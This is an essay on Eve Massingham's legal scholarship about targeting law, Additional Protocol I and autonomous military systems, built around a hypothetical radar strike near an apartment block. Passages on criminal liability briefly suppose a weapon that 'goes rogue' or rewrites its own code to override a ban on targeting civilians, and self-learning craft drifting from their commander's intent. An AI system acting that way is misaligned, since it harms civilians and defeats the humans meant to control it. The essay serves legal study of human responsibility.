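# Eve Massingham on Targeting Law and Autonomous Military Systems

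## Who is Eve Massingham, and what does targeting law require?

Eve Massingham is an Australian lawyer and scholar of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how parties fight armed conflicts. From 2019 to 2022 she worked at the University of Queensland on what IHL requires when military aircraft, ships, radio systems or weapons operate with some autonomy. Her papers draw on targeting law, the part of IHL that governs what an armed force may attack and how much care it owes to civilians. Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a treaty that states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The Protocol does not mention autonomy, so anyone applying it to autonomous weapons has to reason from rules that diplomats wrote with human crews in mind.

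### The author and the papers

Massingham has spent most of her career in the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, according to her University of Queensland staff profile, *Dr Eve Massingham*. She graduated from Duntroon, the Australian Army's officer college, as a reservist in 2001 and was admitted as a lawyer in 2004. She worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL and protects victims of war, as legal adviser for East Africa from 2016 to 2018 and for Southern Africa in 2019. She held the Queensland post from September 2019 to August 2022. She was a policy adviser in the ICRC's Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit in 2022 and 2023, and the ICRC's legal adviser for the Pacific in 2025. Late that year she returned to the Australian Red Cross, where she had worked for many years before 2016.

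Massingham does not necessarily share the ICRC's positions. For example, the ICRC wants a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, but her employment there doesn't show whether she agrees.

At Queensland she belonged to Law and the Future of War, a research group led by Rain Liivoja that studies how law "constrains, enables or ignores technological change" (University of Queensland, *Law and the Future of War*). The Australian government largely funded the group through Trusted Autonomous Systems, a Defence Cooperative Research Centre. The centre backed a five-year, $9 million study by Queensland and the University of New South Wales Canberra. *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (University of Queensland, 2019) called the study the world's biggest investment in the social side of military robotics. The centre also supports companies that build autonomous equipment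 for the Australian military, including weapons that need no "real-time human trigger-puller", as Liivoja put it in *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems* (University of Queensland). Massingham states in her papers that the views are her own. The funding is no reason to discount them, though it may help explain why she mostly writes about how a military could use such systems lawfully, and seldom about whether it should have them.

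The relevant papers are short and scattered. Massingham alone wrote *Radio silence* (2020), on autonomous aircraft and communication, *Navigating to autonomy* (2021), on Australian military aircraft, and *Automation of the Spectrum, Automation and the Spectrum* (2021), on radio frequencies. She wrote *Taking care against the computer* (2021), on digital infrastructure, *Testing knowledge* (2021), on weapons reviews and war crimes trials, and *AUKUS* (2023), on the shared use of the oceans, with Simon McKenzie. She also wrote *The legal requirement for command and the future of autonomous military platforms* (2022) with McKenzie and Liivoja, and *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war* (2022) with Dale Stephens.

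Each of these works addresses a narrower problem than targeting by autonomous weapons in general, and discusses the targeting rules in relation to that problem, so a reader needs to know the rules first.

### The rules, and a radar beside a housing block

Suppose an air force orders the crew of a strike aircraft to destroy an enemy air-defence radar. The radar sits on a trailer forty metres from an apartment block where about sixty people live. A planning officer prepares the mission and a pilot flies it. Under Article 49(1) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, any act of violence against the enemy counts as an attack, even in defence. Firing on the radar is therefore an attack, and every rule below applies to it.

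The first rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A military radar meets the first condition by its nature, since it exists to find aircraft. But if the front has moved and nobody will fly there again, destroying the radar may no longer offer a definite military advantage.

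The apartment block is a civilian object. If the planner suspects that soldiers sleep on the top floor but cannot confirm it, Article 52(3) requires her to presume they do not. Article 50(1) contains a similar presumption for people of uncertain status.

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. If a pilot cannot find the radar and bombs the neighbourhood anyway, the attack is indiscriminate because it is not directed at a specific military objective. It is also indiscriminate to attack the radar with a bomb that may land anywhere within three hundred metres, because the pilot cannot direct such a weapon at the radar. The article also prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. If an enemy command post stood at the far end of the street, Article 51(5)(a) would forbid the air force to treat the whole street as one target.

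Proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), applies even when the target is lawful and the aim is good. It bans an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose the planner's staff estimate that a large bomb would bring down the near wall of the block and kill twenty residents, while a small guided missile would break windows and perhaps injure two. The treaty doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. If the radar protects a single fuel store, twenty deaths look excessive. If it covers the whole coast on the eve of a landing, the judgement is much harder. The test concerns what the planner could expect when she decided, so the actual number of casualties doesn't determine whether she broke the rule. A strike that kills civilians can therefore be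 lawful. As Massingham puts it, IHL obliges parties to limit the effects of armed conflict, not to eliminate them.

Article 57 turns these prohibitions into positive duties. Its first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Massingham stresses that "operations" is much broader than "attacks". Following the commentary on the Protocol, she takes operations to include movements and manoeuvres that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. The duty therefore covers the loaded aircraft's route over the town, before anyone has fired.

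The second paragraph requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, which here might mean taking new photographs and checking that the trailer is still transmitting. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. The planner might choose the small missile, an approach from the side away from the block, and an hour when most residents are at work. If she still expects excessive harm to civilians, she must not go ahead with the attack.

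Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack, so on its ordinary reading the duty extends to the pilot. If he sees on the final approach that the trailer has gone and a bus is standing there instead, he must break off the attack. The attacker must also give effective warning to civilians whom the attack may affect, "unless circumstances do not permit". A warning would give the enemy time to tow this radar away, so the planner has a fair case for not giving one, which she would not have if the target were a concrete bunker. If a second radar in open country offers a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires her to choose that one.

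Massingham writes that the law "does not require the deployment of any specific weapon or tactic", even one with better humanitarian outcomes, and she infers that no state has to use autonomy even where it would improve compliance. That seems right about what states must buy, but it looks too broad for a planner who has both the bomb and the missile available. If the missile would do the job with less harm to civilians and without any real military disadvantage, Article 57(2)(a)(ii) appears to oblige the planner to use it.

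The defender also has duties. Article 58 requires each party, "to the maximum extent feasible", to try to move civilians under its control away from military objectives, to avoid placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take other necessary precautions, such as building shelters. The party that placed the radar beside the block has probably breached Article 58 unless no other site was suitable, though lawyers dispute how strict the duty is. The attacker must still take precautions despite such a breach. Under Article 51(8), this applies even where a defender deliberately uses civilians as a shield.

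Some of these steps require finding or estimating facts. Others require value judgements, on which two honest officers with the same information could disagree.

| Rule | Finding or estimate of fact | Judgement of value |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (48, 52(2)) | Is this a military radar, and is it working? | Is the advantage of destroying it today "definite"? |
| Indiscriminate attacks (51(4)) | How near its aim point does the weapon land, and how far does the blast reach? | How much scatter is tolerable beside a housing block? |
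| Proportionality (51(5)(b)) | How many residents will be at home, and what will the blast do to them? | Is that harm "excessive" for this radar? |
| Verification (57(2)(a)(i)) | What do the latest images and signals show? | How sure is sure enough, and is another reconnaissance flight worth the risk? |
| Choice of weapon and timing (57(2)(a)(ii)) | Which weapons are to hand, and when is the block emptiest? | How much extra danger should the aircrew accept to spare residents? |
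| Cancellation (57(2)(b)) | What has changed since take-off? | Does the change make the expected harm excessive? |
| Warning (57(2)(c)) | Would the enemy move the radar? | Does that loss justify silence? |
| Defender's precautions (58) | Would another site give the same coverage? | How much coverage must the defender give up? |

The columns are not cleanly separated. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* puts even the definitions of military objective and combatant in the value column, as matters for "context-specific and values-based assessments". That seems overstated for a military radar, which the ICRC itself classes as a military objective by nature. The description fits better when an ordinary building becomes a target only because of how someone uses it. Further reconnaissance, however, could never settle whether harm is "excessive".

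Treaties bind only the states that ratify them. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, according to the encyclopaedia article of the same name. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. Customary law fills much of this gap. Jean-Marie Henckaerts, who headed the ICRC's study of customary law, explained in *Customary law* (2005), published in the International Review of the Red Cross, that a customary rule needs state practice that is "virtually uniform, extensive and representative" and a belief among states that the law requires or permits that practice. Such a rule binds every party to a conflict, whichever treaties it has ratified.

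The study found that nearly everything in the radar example meets the test. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* includes distinction, the definition of a military objective, the bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, constant care, each of the precautions in attack, and the defender's duties. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) add in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* that no state had made a reservation to Article 57(1), on constant care.

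Most of the listed rules also apply in civil wars. Three are listed as only "arguably" applying there: the duties to choose the less harmful of two similar targets, to keep military objectives out of populated areas, and to move civilians away from those objectives. The listed rules on distinction do not include the presumptions for cases of doubt. If the aircraft in the example were American, its crew would therefore owe almost the same duties under customary law, but the planner's obligation to presume that the top floor is civilian would have a weaker legal basis.

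### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC and many states use essentially this definition. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a stored description, which the ICRC calls a "target profile". Such a weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with the close-in guns that some warships use against incoming missiles. It finds that militaries have so far used most autonomous weapons where there are no civilians.

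No treaty regulates autonomous weapons as a class. Massingham and McKenzie conclude in *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial* that the general rules therefore govern them, and that the people who use a weapon are responsible for what it does. Other duties apply before any attack, including a state's duty to review the legality of each new weapon and the requirement that military aircraft and warships have a commander.

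The radar strike could use an aircraft with no crew on board and still involve no autonomous weapon. A pilot who fires by remote control from a ground station chooses the target just as he would from the cockpit. "Uncrewed" covers both remotely controlled and autonomous craft, and the University of Queensland's *Uncrewed military platforms* treats the legal position of remotely controlled craft as much simpler. Software that sifts radio signals and recommends the radar as a target is not an autonomous weapon either, so long as a person decides whether to attack. The same is true of an aircraft that flies itself to the area and waits for an order to fire. That last case matters because several of Massingham's papers concern autonomous platforms, which may or may not choose what to attack.

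Now suppose the planner launches a munition that circles over the district for six hours and dives on the source of the first transmission that matches an enemy radar. She has chosen a kind of target, an area and a period, but she does not know which radar the munition will hit or when, and she cannot know who will be standing beside the trailer then.

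## Who must judge whether an attack is lawful, the user or the machine?

The planner's circling munition resembles a real weapon, the Israeli Harpy NG, which attacks enemy radars and can stay in the air for up to nine hours (Jensen, 2020, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*). A sensor reading triggers such a weapon's strike, and the officer who launched it may be asleep by then. Somebody must still have judged that the radar was a military objective and that the harm to civilians would not be excessive. Massingham argues that the user must make this judgment. Few lawyers in this debate would relieve the user of that duty, but they disagree about how much of the judging a machine may do, how long before the strike a person may do the rest, and how precisely that person must know the target.

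### The user answers for the weapon

In the policy brief that accompanies *Testing knowledge*, Massingham and McKenzie argue that military personnel use a weapon when they decide it is operationally useful. That is a human decision, even if nobody picks the individual target afterwards, and it makes those personnel "ultimately responsible for what happens when a weapon is used". They cannot legally "outsource" that responsibility to a machine. The right question about an autonomous weapon is therefore whether people can use it in compliance with the law, not whether the weapon can itself "apply" the law.

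For Massingham and McKenzie, a machine's inability to tell soldiers from civilians is a fact that the user has to allow for. An artillery shell cannot tell a tank from a tractor either. This matters for a common argument against autonomous weapons, which holds that they are unlawful because the law requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and machines cannot do so reliably.

Massingham and McKenzie say that lawfulness depends on a system's features, its technical capabilities and the circumstances of its use. Suppose the planner's munition cannot distinguish a military radar from the one at a civilian airport. She may be able to launch it lawfully over a stretch of front where only military radars transmit, but she cannot lawfully launch it over a city with a working airport.

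So the thesis supports neither a ban on autonomous weapons as a class nor a general permission to use them. Good results in trials would not excuse a planner who never asked what else was transmitting in the area. The same test would rule out a weapon completely if it behaved so erratically that nobody could ever use it lawfully.

Massingham and McKenzie go too far when they write in the brief that IHL and international criminal law focus on the conduct of humans, "not the conduct of States". That is true of criminal courts, the brief's main subject, but Articles 48 and 58 of Additional Protocol I address the parties to the conflict. Government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states have mostly discussed autonomous weapons, were more accurate in 2019 when they agreed that IHL imposes obligations "on States, parties to armed conflict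 and individuals, not machines" (Bruun, Bo and Goussac 2023, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*). The difference would matter if an air force gave the planner a munition whose target profiles it had never properly tested, because her state would have broken the law even if she were blameless.

### Could a machine do the judging?

A commander might answer for a legal analysis done by a machine, just as a company director answers for accounts she did not add up herself. Jensen, an American law professor, argues that Article 57 allows this. He reads it as requiring an analysis but not a human analyst, and he argues that machines may one day do the analysis as well as people or better. He wants the legal standard to be the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible". He also quotes Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense,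 who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but should not be an end in itself.

Jensen's best evidence is an example he borrows from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot attacks in weather too poor to see the target. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has reviewed the target beforehand. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and a guidance system steers it. The pilot never gathers intelligence or performs a legal analysis, and such attacks are routine. The example shows that the pilot need not make the judgement, but people in the targeting cell still judged that particular target, so it doesn't show that an attack can do without human judgement.

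The wording of Article 57 supports the same conclusion. Paragraph 2(a) places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland complained that this phrase might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to the high command. Most delegations wanted a single provision that would also cover close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. Jensen reads the phrase more broadly still, to include those who develop, review and approve a weapon, but they are all people too. Paragraph 2(b), the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, supports his position better because it doesn't specify who must act. A munition might satisfy it by breaking off its dive when a bus had replaced the radar trailer.

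The ICRC divides the work between people and machines differently. In the December 2025 version of its position paper, it accepts that machines can carry out "certain technical tasks". But it insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, and must also judge whether the machine's part in the process is good enough.

States have not settled the matter. Bruun and colleagues brought 27 legal experts together in Stockholm in November 2022 and found broad agreement that people may use autonomous functions to inform, support and partly carry out the decisions IHL requires. The experts also broadly agreed that this reliance has limits, but not on where those limits lie. Some thought today's limits were technical rather than legal, which is close to Jensen's view. If they are right, the limits will loosen as the machines improve.

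Proportionality is the hardest assessment to hand over to a machine. Several participants in Stockholm pointed out that a machine could weigh civilian harm against military advantage only if its users were willing to put numbers on both. The people who chose those numbers would still be making a value judgement, but they would be making it in advance for many attacks at once, without knowing the facts of any of them.

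Jensen is therefore right that Article 57 doesn't require a person to perform every step. But his conclusion that it requires no human judgement doesn't follow, because somebody among "those who plan or decide" still has to be satisfied that the machine's analysis is adequate for the particular attack.

Jensen also asks whether the weapon itself can apply the law, a question that Massingham and McKenzie reject. He writes that states may not employ an autonomous weapon that "cannot apply precautions, including the principle of distinction". Taken literally, this would rule out the Harpy NG, which strikes signals that match set parameters and cannot weigh the value of destroying a radar against the harm to people living beside it. Jensen presumably doesn't intend this, since he argues that Article 57 is no insurmountable obstacle to such weapons. Massingham and McKenzie avoid the problem because,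 on their view, the planner can make that judgment before launch.

### How recent must the judgement be?

If nobody may outsource the judgement and nobody intervenes after activation, the user must finish judging before activating the weapon. Massingham and McKenzie do not say this explicitly, but the ICRC does. It treats each engagement by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The user must therefore assess every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period of its operation, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

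This is a lot of work for the planner, who has to consider every place in the district where a radar might stand over the next six hours. A school may let its pupils out at three. The front may move, so that a radar worth destroying at noon is no longer worth destroying at five. The ICRC gives her some help with assessing military advantage. She may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack if the strikes are part of a concerted attack on the enemy's air-defence system, but she has to justify each one separately if they are unconnected.

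The ICRC concludes that nobody can make such an assessment without strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings, and it wants a treaty to impose them. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any that target people. It would restrict all others to military objectives by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, and to places where no civilians are present. It would also limit how long each weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of times it strikes, and would require human supervision wherever feasible.

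The ICRC says these limits are grounded in existing law, and also that states disagree about what existing law requires. A user who must foresee every strike clearly needs some boundary in time and space. The exclusion of all places with civilians is harder to find in the Protocol, which allows attacks that will harm civilians so long as the harm is not excessive, and this limit looks like a proposal for new law. If the planner may fire a guided missile at a radar forty metres from a housing block, it isn't obvious why she may not send an autonomous munition ten minutes after checking the street.

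According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States and the United Kingdom would allow a longer gap, with people exercising judgement well before the weapon engages if the technology and circumstances allow. The opposing view is that the judgement must be "reasonably temporally proximate" to the attack to stay valid. Jensen quotes the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre as saying that nobody has been able to call back a projectile since the first person threw a rock in anger, but a thrown rock is in the air for only a second or two.

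The Protocol does not set a limit in hours. A sensible test would be whether the facts behind the judgement are likely to hold until the weapon strikes. The ICRC similarly asks for targets whose legal status will probably stay stable. For example, an enemy warship at sea will still be one this evening, but the street around the radar could fill with people within minutes.

### How specific must the target be?

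Article 51(4) requires attacks to be directed at "a specific military objective". According to Bruun and colleagues, some argue that this can be a class of targets, such as enemy radars of a certain type, while others say that for autonomous weapons it must be one particular target.

Like Massingham and McKenzie, Wood (2026), who works on military ethics in Hamburg, starts from the view that IHL "imposes obligations on belligerents, not their equipment". In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he argues that the principle mainly governs how people use weapons, so it cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous ones. He accepts that it will forbid particular uses, and that less predictable weapons will have fewer lawful uses.

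The ICRC also holds that the duties fall on people, but it and Wood reach opposite results on similar facts. For example, an officer might want to attack armoured vehicles in an area that also contains construction machinery, using a weapon that sometimes misidentifies one as the other. The ICRC would consider the attack indiscriminate if the officer could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. Wood thinks it may be lawful, provided that destroying the armour matters enough, no available weapon is more discriminate, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the advantage.

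Wood defends this approach with a harder example. An enemy command centre in a city holds many soldiers and between five and ten civilians. Wood stipulates that proportionality would permit up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers, but would also shoot three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. One objection is that the bomb would kill civilians incidentally, whereas the drone would select them and shoot them. Wood replies that only the officer attacks, because a drone is not an agent, and that the officer is attacking the command centre.

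That reply takes the human-user thesis about as far as it will go, and reveals a danger. If a machine's selections never count as the object of an attack, an officer could name a whole area as the target and call every civilian the weapon picks out incidental harm. Article 51(5)(a) rules out the crudest version of this by forbidding attacks that treat separate objectives in a town as one. Wood's argument is most plausible for the command centre, a single objective that the officer could lawfully bomb. It is much weaker for armour scattered among building sites, because each vehicle is a separate target and the officer launches the weapon expecting some of the targets to be excavators. In that case, the ICRC's answer seems closer to the text.

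The formula in *Testing knowledge* is compatible with either answer. The ICRC and Wood both ask whether people can use the weapon in compliance with the law, but they disagree about what compliance requires.

### Is there ever a duty to use autonomy?

Just before the conclusion of her paper on the radio spectrum, Massingham claims that nobody has to use autonomy, even where it would improve compliance. She reasons that a weapon must comply with the law but need not be the least harmful one. Her only support is a footnote to a 2020 submission by her own research group to the Australian Defence Force, and she does not discuss Article 57(2)(a)(ii) in that passage.

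Article 57 requires all feasible precautions to protect civilians when choosing weapons, which is a problem for Massingham because a duty about choice requires a comparison. A bomb may be lawful when it is the only weapon available and unlawful when a less harmful one is available for the same job. An officer therefore can't first establish that the bomb complies with the law and then disregard the alternative, as Massingham's reasoning would allow. Her reasoning does hold for enemy soldiers, because the law bans weapons that cause them superfluous injury but doesn't require the mildest weapon available.

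Wood's conclusion is the opposite of hers. In his example, choosing the bomb over the drone would be illegal, and he says that using autonomous weapons will sometimes be "obligatory". He allows an exception where the attacker needs to keep the drone for another mission, because what is "feasible" depends partly on military considerations.

An attacker cannot have a duty to choose an unlawful means, so this example fails if the drone's mistakes breach the principle of distinction. But the point still holds in easier cases. Suppose the planner has the large bomb from the radar example and an autonomous munition with a small warhead, and has good grounds to believe that the munition will strike only the radar trailer. If the munition would do the job as well as the bomb and spare the residents next door, Article 57 does not allow her to choose the bomb.

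The ICRC also holds that the law regulates the choice of weapon, though its examples mostly favour human control. If a non-autonomous weapon would let a person stop the strike in time, or allow for a warning, the rules on precautions may require the attacker to use it instead. Between two autonomous weapons, they may require the one that a person can quickly switch off. The provision itself doesn't favour autonomous or non-autonomous weapons.

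In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the lawyer Davit Khachatryan makes a related argument about Fury, an uncrewed aircraft that the company Anduril is developing for the US Air Force. Aircraft of this kind would fly ahead of crewed fighters, draw enemy fire and extend the range of the pilots' sensors. The law judges pilots by the information reasonably available to them at the time. Khachatryan argues that if these aircraft give pilots more information and a few more seconds to think, "humans have fewer excuses for misjudgment", and the law will require more of them in verifying targets and calling off attacks.

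Khachatryan's argument could easily be extended to a duty to use wingmen in some cases, though he does not say that an air force must buy them or send them on every mission. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so a commander would struggle to justify leaving a wingman on the ground if it was ready and could easily check the radar site. But the wingman would have to be reliable, and Khachatryan wants proof from trials with jamming, decoys and civilian clutter. He also warns that pilots tend to trust a machine's suggestions too readily.

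The text supports a conditional duty better than it supports Massingham's unqualified denial. She is right that the law prescribes no particular weapon, and Article 57 does not oblige a state to acquire one. But a commander who already has a lawful autonomous option, and good reason to expect it to spare civilians without serious military disadvantage, must use it or find something at least as good. Awkwardly, two air forces could then drop the same bomb on the same radar, and only the better-equipped one would break the law.

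## How can a human decision be carried through design and deployment?

If the user of an autonomous weapon has to make all her judgments before she activates it, her decision must still govern what happens once she can no longer correct it. Massingham has worked on two rules that could help. One requires warships and military aircraft to have a commander. The other requires new weapons to be reviewed, and the user can learn from a good review what a weapon is likely to do.

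### Command without a commander on board

Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship is a warship only if, among other things, a commissioned officer commands it. No treaty defines military aircraft, but customary law, as written down in the 1923 Hague Rules of Aerial Warfare, sets a similar condition for them. In *Command in the Age of Autonomy* (2020), Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja asked how much autonomy a craft can have before nobody commands it.

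They saw no great difficulty with remote control, since an operator directs the craft. They thought the same was arguably true of a preprogrammed craft, provided that people under military discipline wrote the program and the craft does only what the program allows. A self-learning craft is harder, because its behaviour may depend on what it met after the programmers had finished. The three left open whether it would be enough for a member of the armed forces to supervise the learning, but they concluded that a craft so autonomous that no member of the armed forces commands it any longer "ceases to be a warship or military aircraft".

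Governments had provided little guidance. Australia, New Zealand and Denmark had included preprogrammed or automated craft in their definitions of military aircraft, with little explanation and no apparent upper limit on autonomy. A non-binding 2013 manual on air and missile warfare had done the same. No navy seemed to have defined warships this way.

Two years later, Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie offered an answer in *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*. They used the standard method for interpreting treaties, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which starts with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Militaries have understood "under the command" in various ways, so the ordinary meaning was inconclusive, as were context and purpose. The three therefore turned to the drafting history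 and to what states had done since. They concluded that a commander need not directly oversee every decision, and that the question is whether the system "is fulfilling the intent of the commander".

That fits the way armed forces already work, since an admiral doesn't approve every turn of a ship's wheel. The support from state practice looks weaker. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice carries most weight when it shows that the parties agree on a treaty's meaning. The definitions used by three countries' forces, all of them about aircraft, hardly show such agreement about warships.

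The test also needs tightening. A learning aircraft might destroy the right radar but fly over the town to do it, a route its commander would have forbidden if she had thought of it. "Destroy the radar" would not state her intent fully enough, so she would have to add limits on place, time and method. A navy also needs to know a vessel's status before it sails, when nobody can yet observe whether it is fulfilling its commander's intent. At that stage it makes sense to ask whether the commander has good grounds to expect that it will, and those grounds have to come from testing.

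The command requirement determines a craft's legal status. Warships and military aircraft may exercise belligerent rights, above all the right to take part in hostilities, and a craft that loses its status loses those rights. The requirement does not settle who must judge whether an attack is proportionate. A bomber with a full crew and an officer in command can carry out a grossly disproportionate attack and remain a military aircraft. The planner's circling munition may not count as an aircraft, but she must still comply with Article 57 before she launches it.

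Command and the targeting rules overlap in the duty of constant care. Massingham and colleagues quote the 2013 manual's commentary, which recommends that a party keep a command and control system able to collect information, evaluate it and direct its units. An air force that has lost contact with its aircraft may still command it in the 2022 sense, but it will struggle to do these three things.

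### From the tester to the user

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account*, the state must first decide what standards an autonomous weapon has to meet to be lawful at all, and then whether particular uses would be lawful.

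Massingham and McKenzie are mainly interested in the record that a review leaves behind. For a conventional weapon, they expect it to cover range, effects and failure rate. For an autonomous one, they add the data that developers used to program or teach it, how predictable it is, and any evidence of self-learning. A planner can use the record of effects to judge what a blast would do forty metres away, and the training data to check whether the developers ever included a town. Self-learning can make the rest of the record less reliable, because after a month in the field the weapon may no longer behave as it did in the tests.

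They accept that not everyone who uses the weapon will see the whole file. How much each level of command receives should depend on the weapon, the risk and the intended use. But the armed forces need to document how they distributed the information, and investigators must be able to see those records.

A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally has to prove that the accused intended the prohibited result or knew that it was "virtually certain". Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is not enough. Massingham and McKenzie therefore expect a conviction to be very difficult if a weapon had "gone rogue" or had rewritten its own code to override a ban on targeting civilians. Someone who deliberately designed or used a weapon to attack civilians would still commit a crime. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the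 same threshold and cites the Katanga case, in which the ICC declined to extend liability to people who foresee a risk and accept it.

So a record of who knew what can help either the prosecution or the defence. Suppose a weapon attacked nearly every ambulance it met in trials. If that result reached the officer who later launched it near a hospital, she can hardly say that she didn't expect it to happen again. If it never left the ministry, the record helps her defence and leads investigators to whoever withheld the result. An officer who fears prosecution may therefore be safer not reading the trial report. The record would show that she chose not to read it, but under the threshold that Massingham and McKenzie describe, that choice alone would not make her a criminal.

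A critic could reply that Massingham and McKenzie have picked the wrong threshold for commanders in virtual certainty. Article 28 of the ICC's Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or "should have known" of them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them. That is a much lower bar. Massingham and McKenzie qualify their account with the words "generally speaking", but they do not discuss Article 28 in their policy brief.

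The omission matters less than it might seem, because Article 28 makes a commander answer for somebody else's crime, and under present law a machine cannot commit one. Zamani reports doubts about whether a weapon could ever be a subordinate, though *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) does apply the doctrine to such weapons. If the officer who launched the weapon lacked the knowledge required for a crime, there is usually no crime that her superior could have prevented. Article 28 would matter if operators knowingly and repeatedly sent the weapon into a crowded market while their commander ignored the strike reports. The review record would then be especially useful to the prosecution in helping to show what the commander should have known.

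Zamani worries that "should have known" loses its meaning when commanders cannot understand the systems they deploy. He discusses one partial remedy, the "advance control directive", in which a commander records her legal and operational intent before deployment. Such a record would also provide a definite standard for judging an aircraft's behaviour under the 2022 command test. But he cautions that nobody has yet shown that learning systems reliably interpret such directives in unpredictable surroundings.

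### An invented example: the radar and the untested town

In a hypothetical case, an air force wants to destroy a radar forty metres from an apartment block. The enemy is jamming radio links, so the air force plans to send an autonomous aircraft. In each of 100 tests in open country, the aircraft passed one civilian object that looked somewhat like a radar, and in 2 of them it mistook the object for a target. Nobody has tested the aircraft in a town.

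The designers made the earliest decisions. They chose which sensor readings count as a radar and whether a planner could draw a boundary on the map, set an expiry time or call the aircraft back. The planner cannot add these controls the night before a mission. Charles Trumbull, an American law professor and former State Department lawyer, makes this point to weapons developers in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). His hypothetical weapon recognises armoured vehicles 99 per cent of the time but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He would reduce the danger by using it at night, when the buses are empty, keeping it 500 feet away from schools and fitting a smaller munition.

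The state's legal reviewers could then approve the aircraft for open country and withhold approval for towns until somebody has tested it there. Suppose they instead approve it for both, with a warning that it hasn't been tested in towns, and the squadron receives the warning along with the figure.

The planner now has an error rate for the wrong kind of place. Trumbull's remedies work because his testers had found that the weapon mistook buses for armour. Nobody knows what this aircraft would mistake for a radar in a town, so she can't program it to avoid the mistake. Flying at night would also be worse here, because the residents would be at home. But she knows where the trailer is. Besides choosing the weapon and the hour as carefully as she would for a pilot, she can confine the aircraft to a small box around the trailer that contains nothing else resembling a radar, and make the permission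 to attack expire after ten minutes. If she can't limit the aircraft in this way, she should use something else. She must also judge whether the harm to the residents would be excessive even if the aircraft finds the right trailer, since the error rate doesn't measure harm from the blast.

At launch, the commander who gives the order has to check that the planner's assumptions are still true. The trailer must still be there, the street must be quiet, and the crew must have loaded the right box and expiry time.

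The figure proves that anyone who received it knew of a small risk in open country. With only 100 tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true error rate there runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. The total risk also depends on how many objects the aircraft passes. If the planner did without the box and let the aircraft search a district with twenty radar-like objects, and the 2 per cent rate held for each of them independently, the chance of at least one misidentification would be about one in three (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). That is a serious risk but far from virtual certainty, so if the aircraft then hit a family's flat, the figure alone would not be enough to convict anyone at the ICC.

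The warning is more damaging to her than the figure because it shows she knew nobody could tell her the risk in a town. Trumbull writes that commanders need not be certain, but that they are also judged on what they reasonably should have known. By that standard, an unbounded search among apartment blocks looks like a failure to take feasible precautions. Her state could be responsible for the breach even if no court could convict her.

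Suppose a bus stops beside the trailer four minutes after launch and forty people get off. If the link has survived and an operator sees them, she must cancel the strike once it is apparent that the harm would be excessive. If she does nothing, prosecutors should have little trouble proving what she knew. They would still have to argue that failing to stop an attack amounts to "launching" one, the word the ICC's Statute uses for the crime of causing clearly excessive civilian harm.

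If jamming has cut the link, nobody learns about the bus in time. Whether the attack was lawful then depends on what the planner could have expected, and a bus stop in her photographs would count against her. The designers might have made the aircraft break off whenever its sensors detected a crowd, which would help if the sensors worked. They might also have made it break off whenever it lost its link, but that would have made it useless under jamming, the conditions the air force chose it for.

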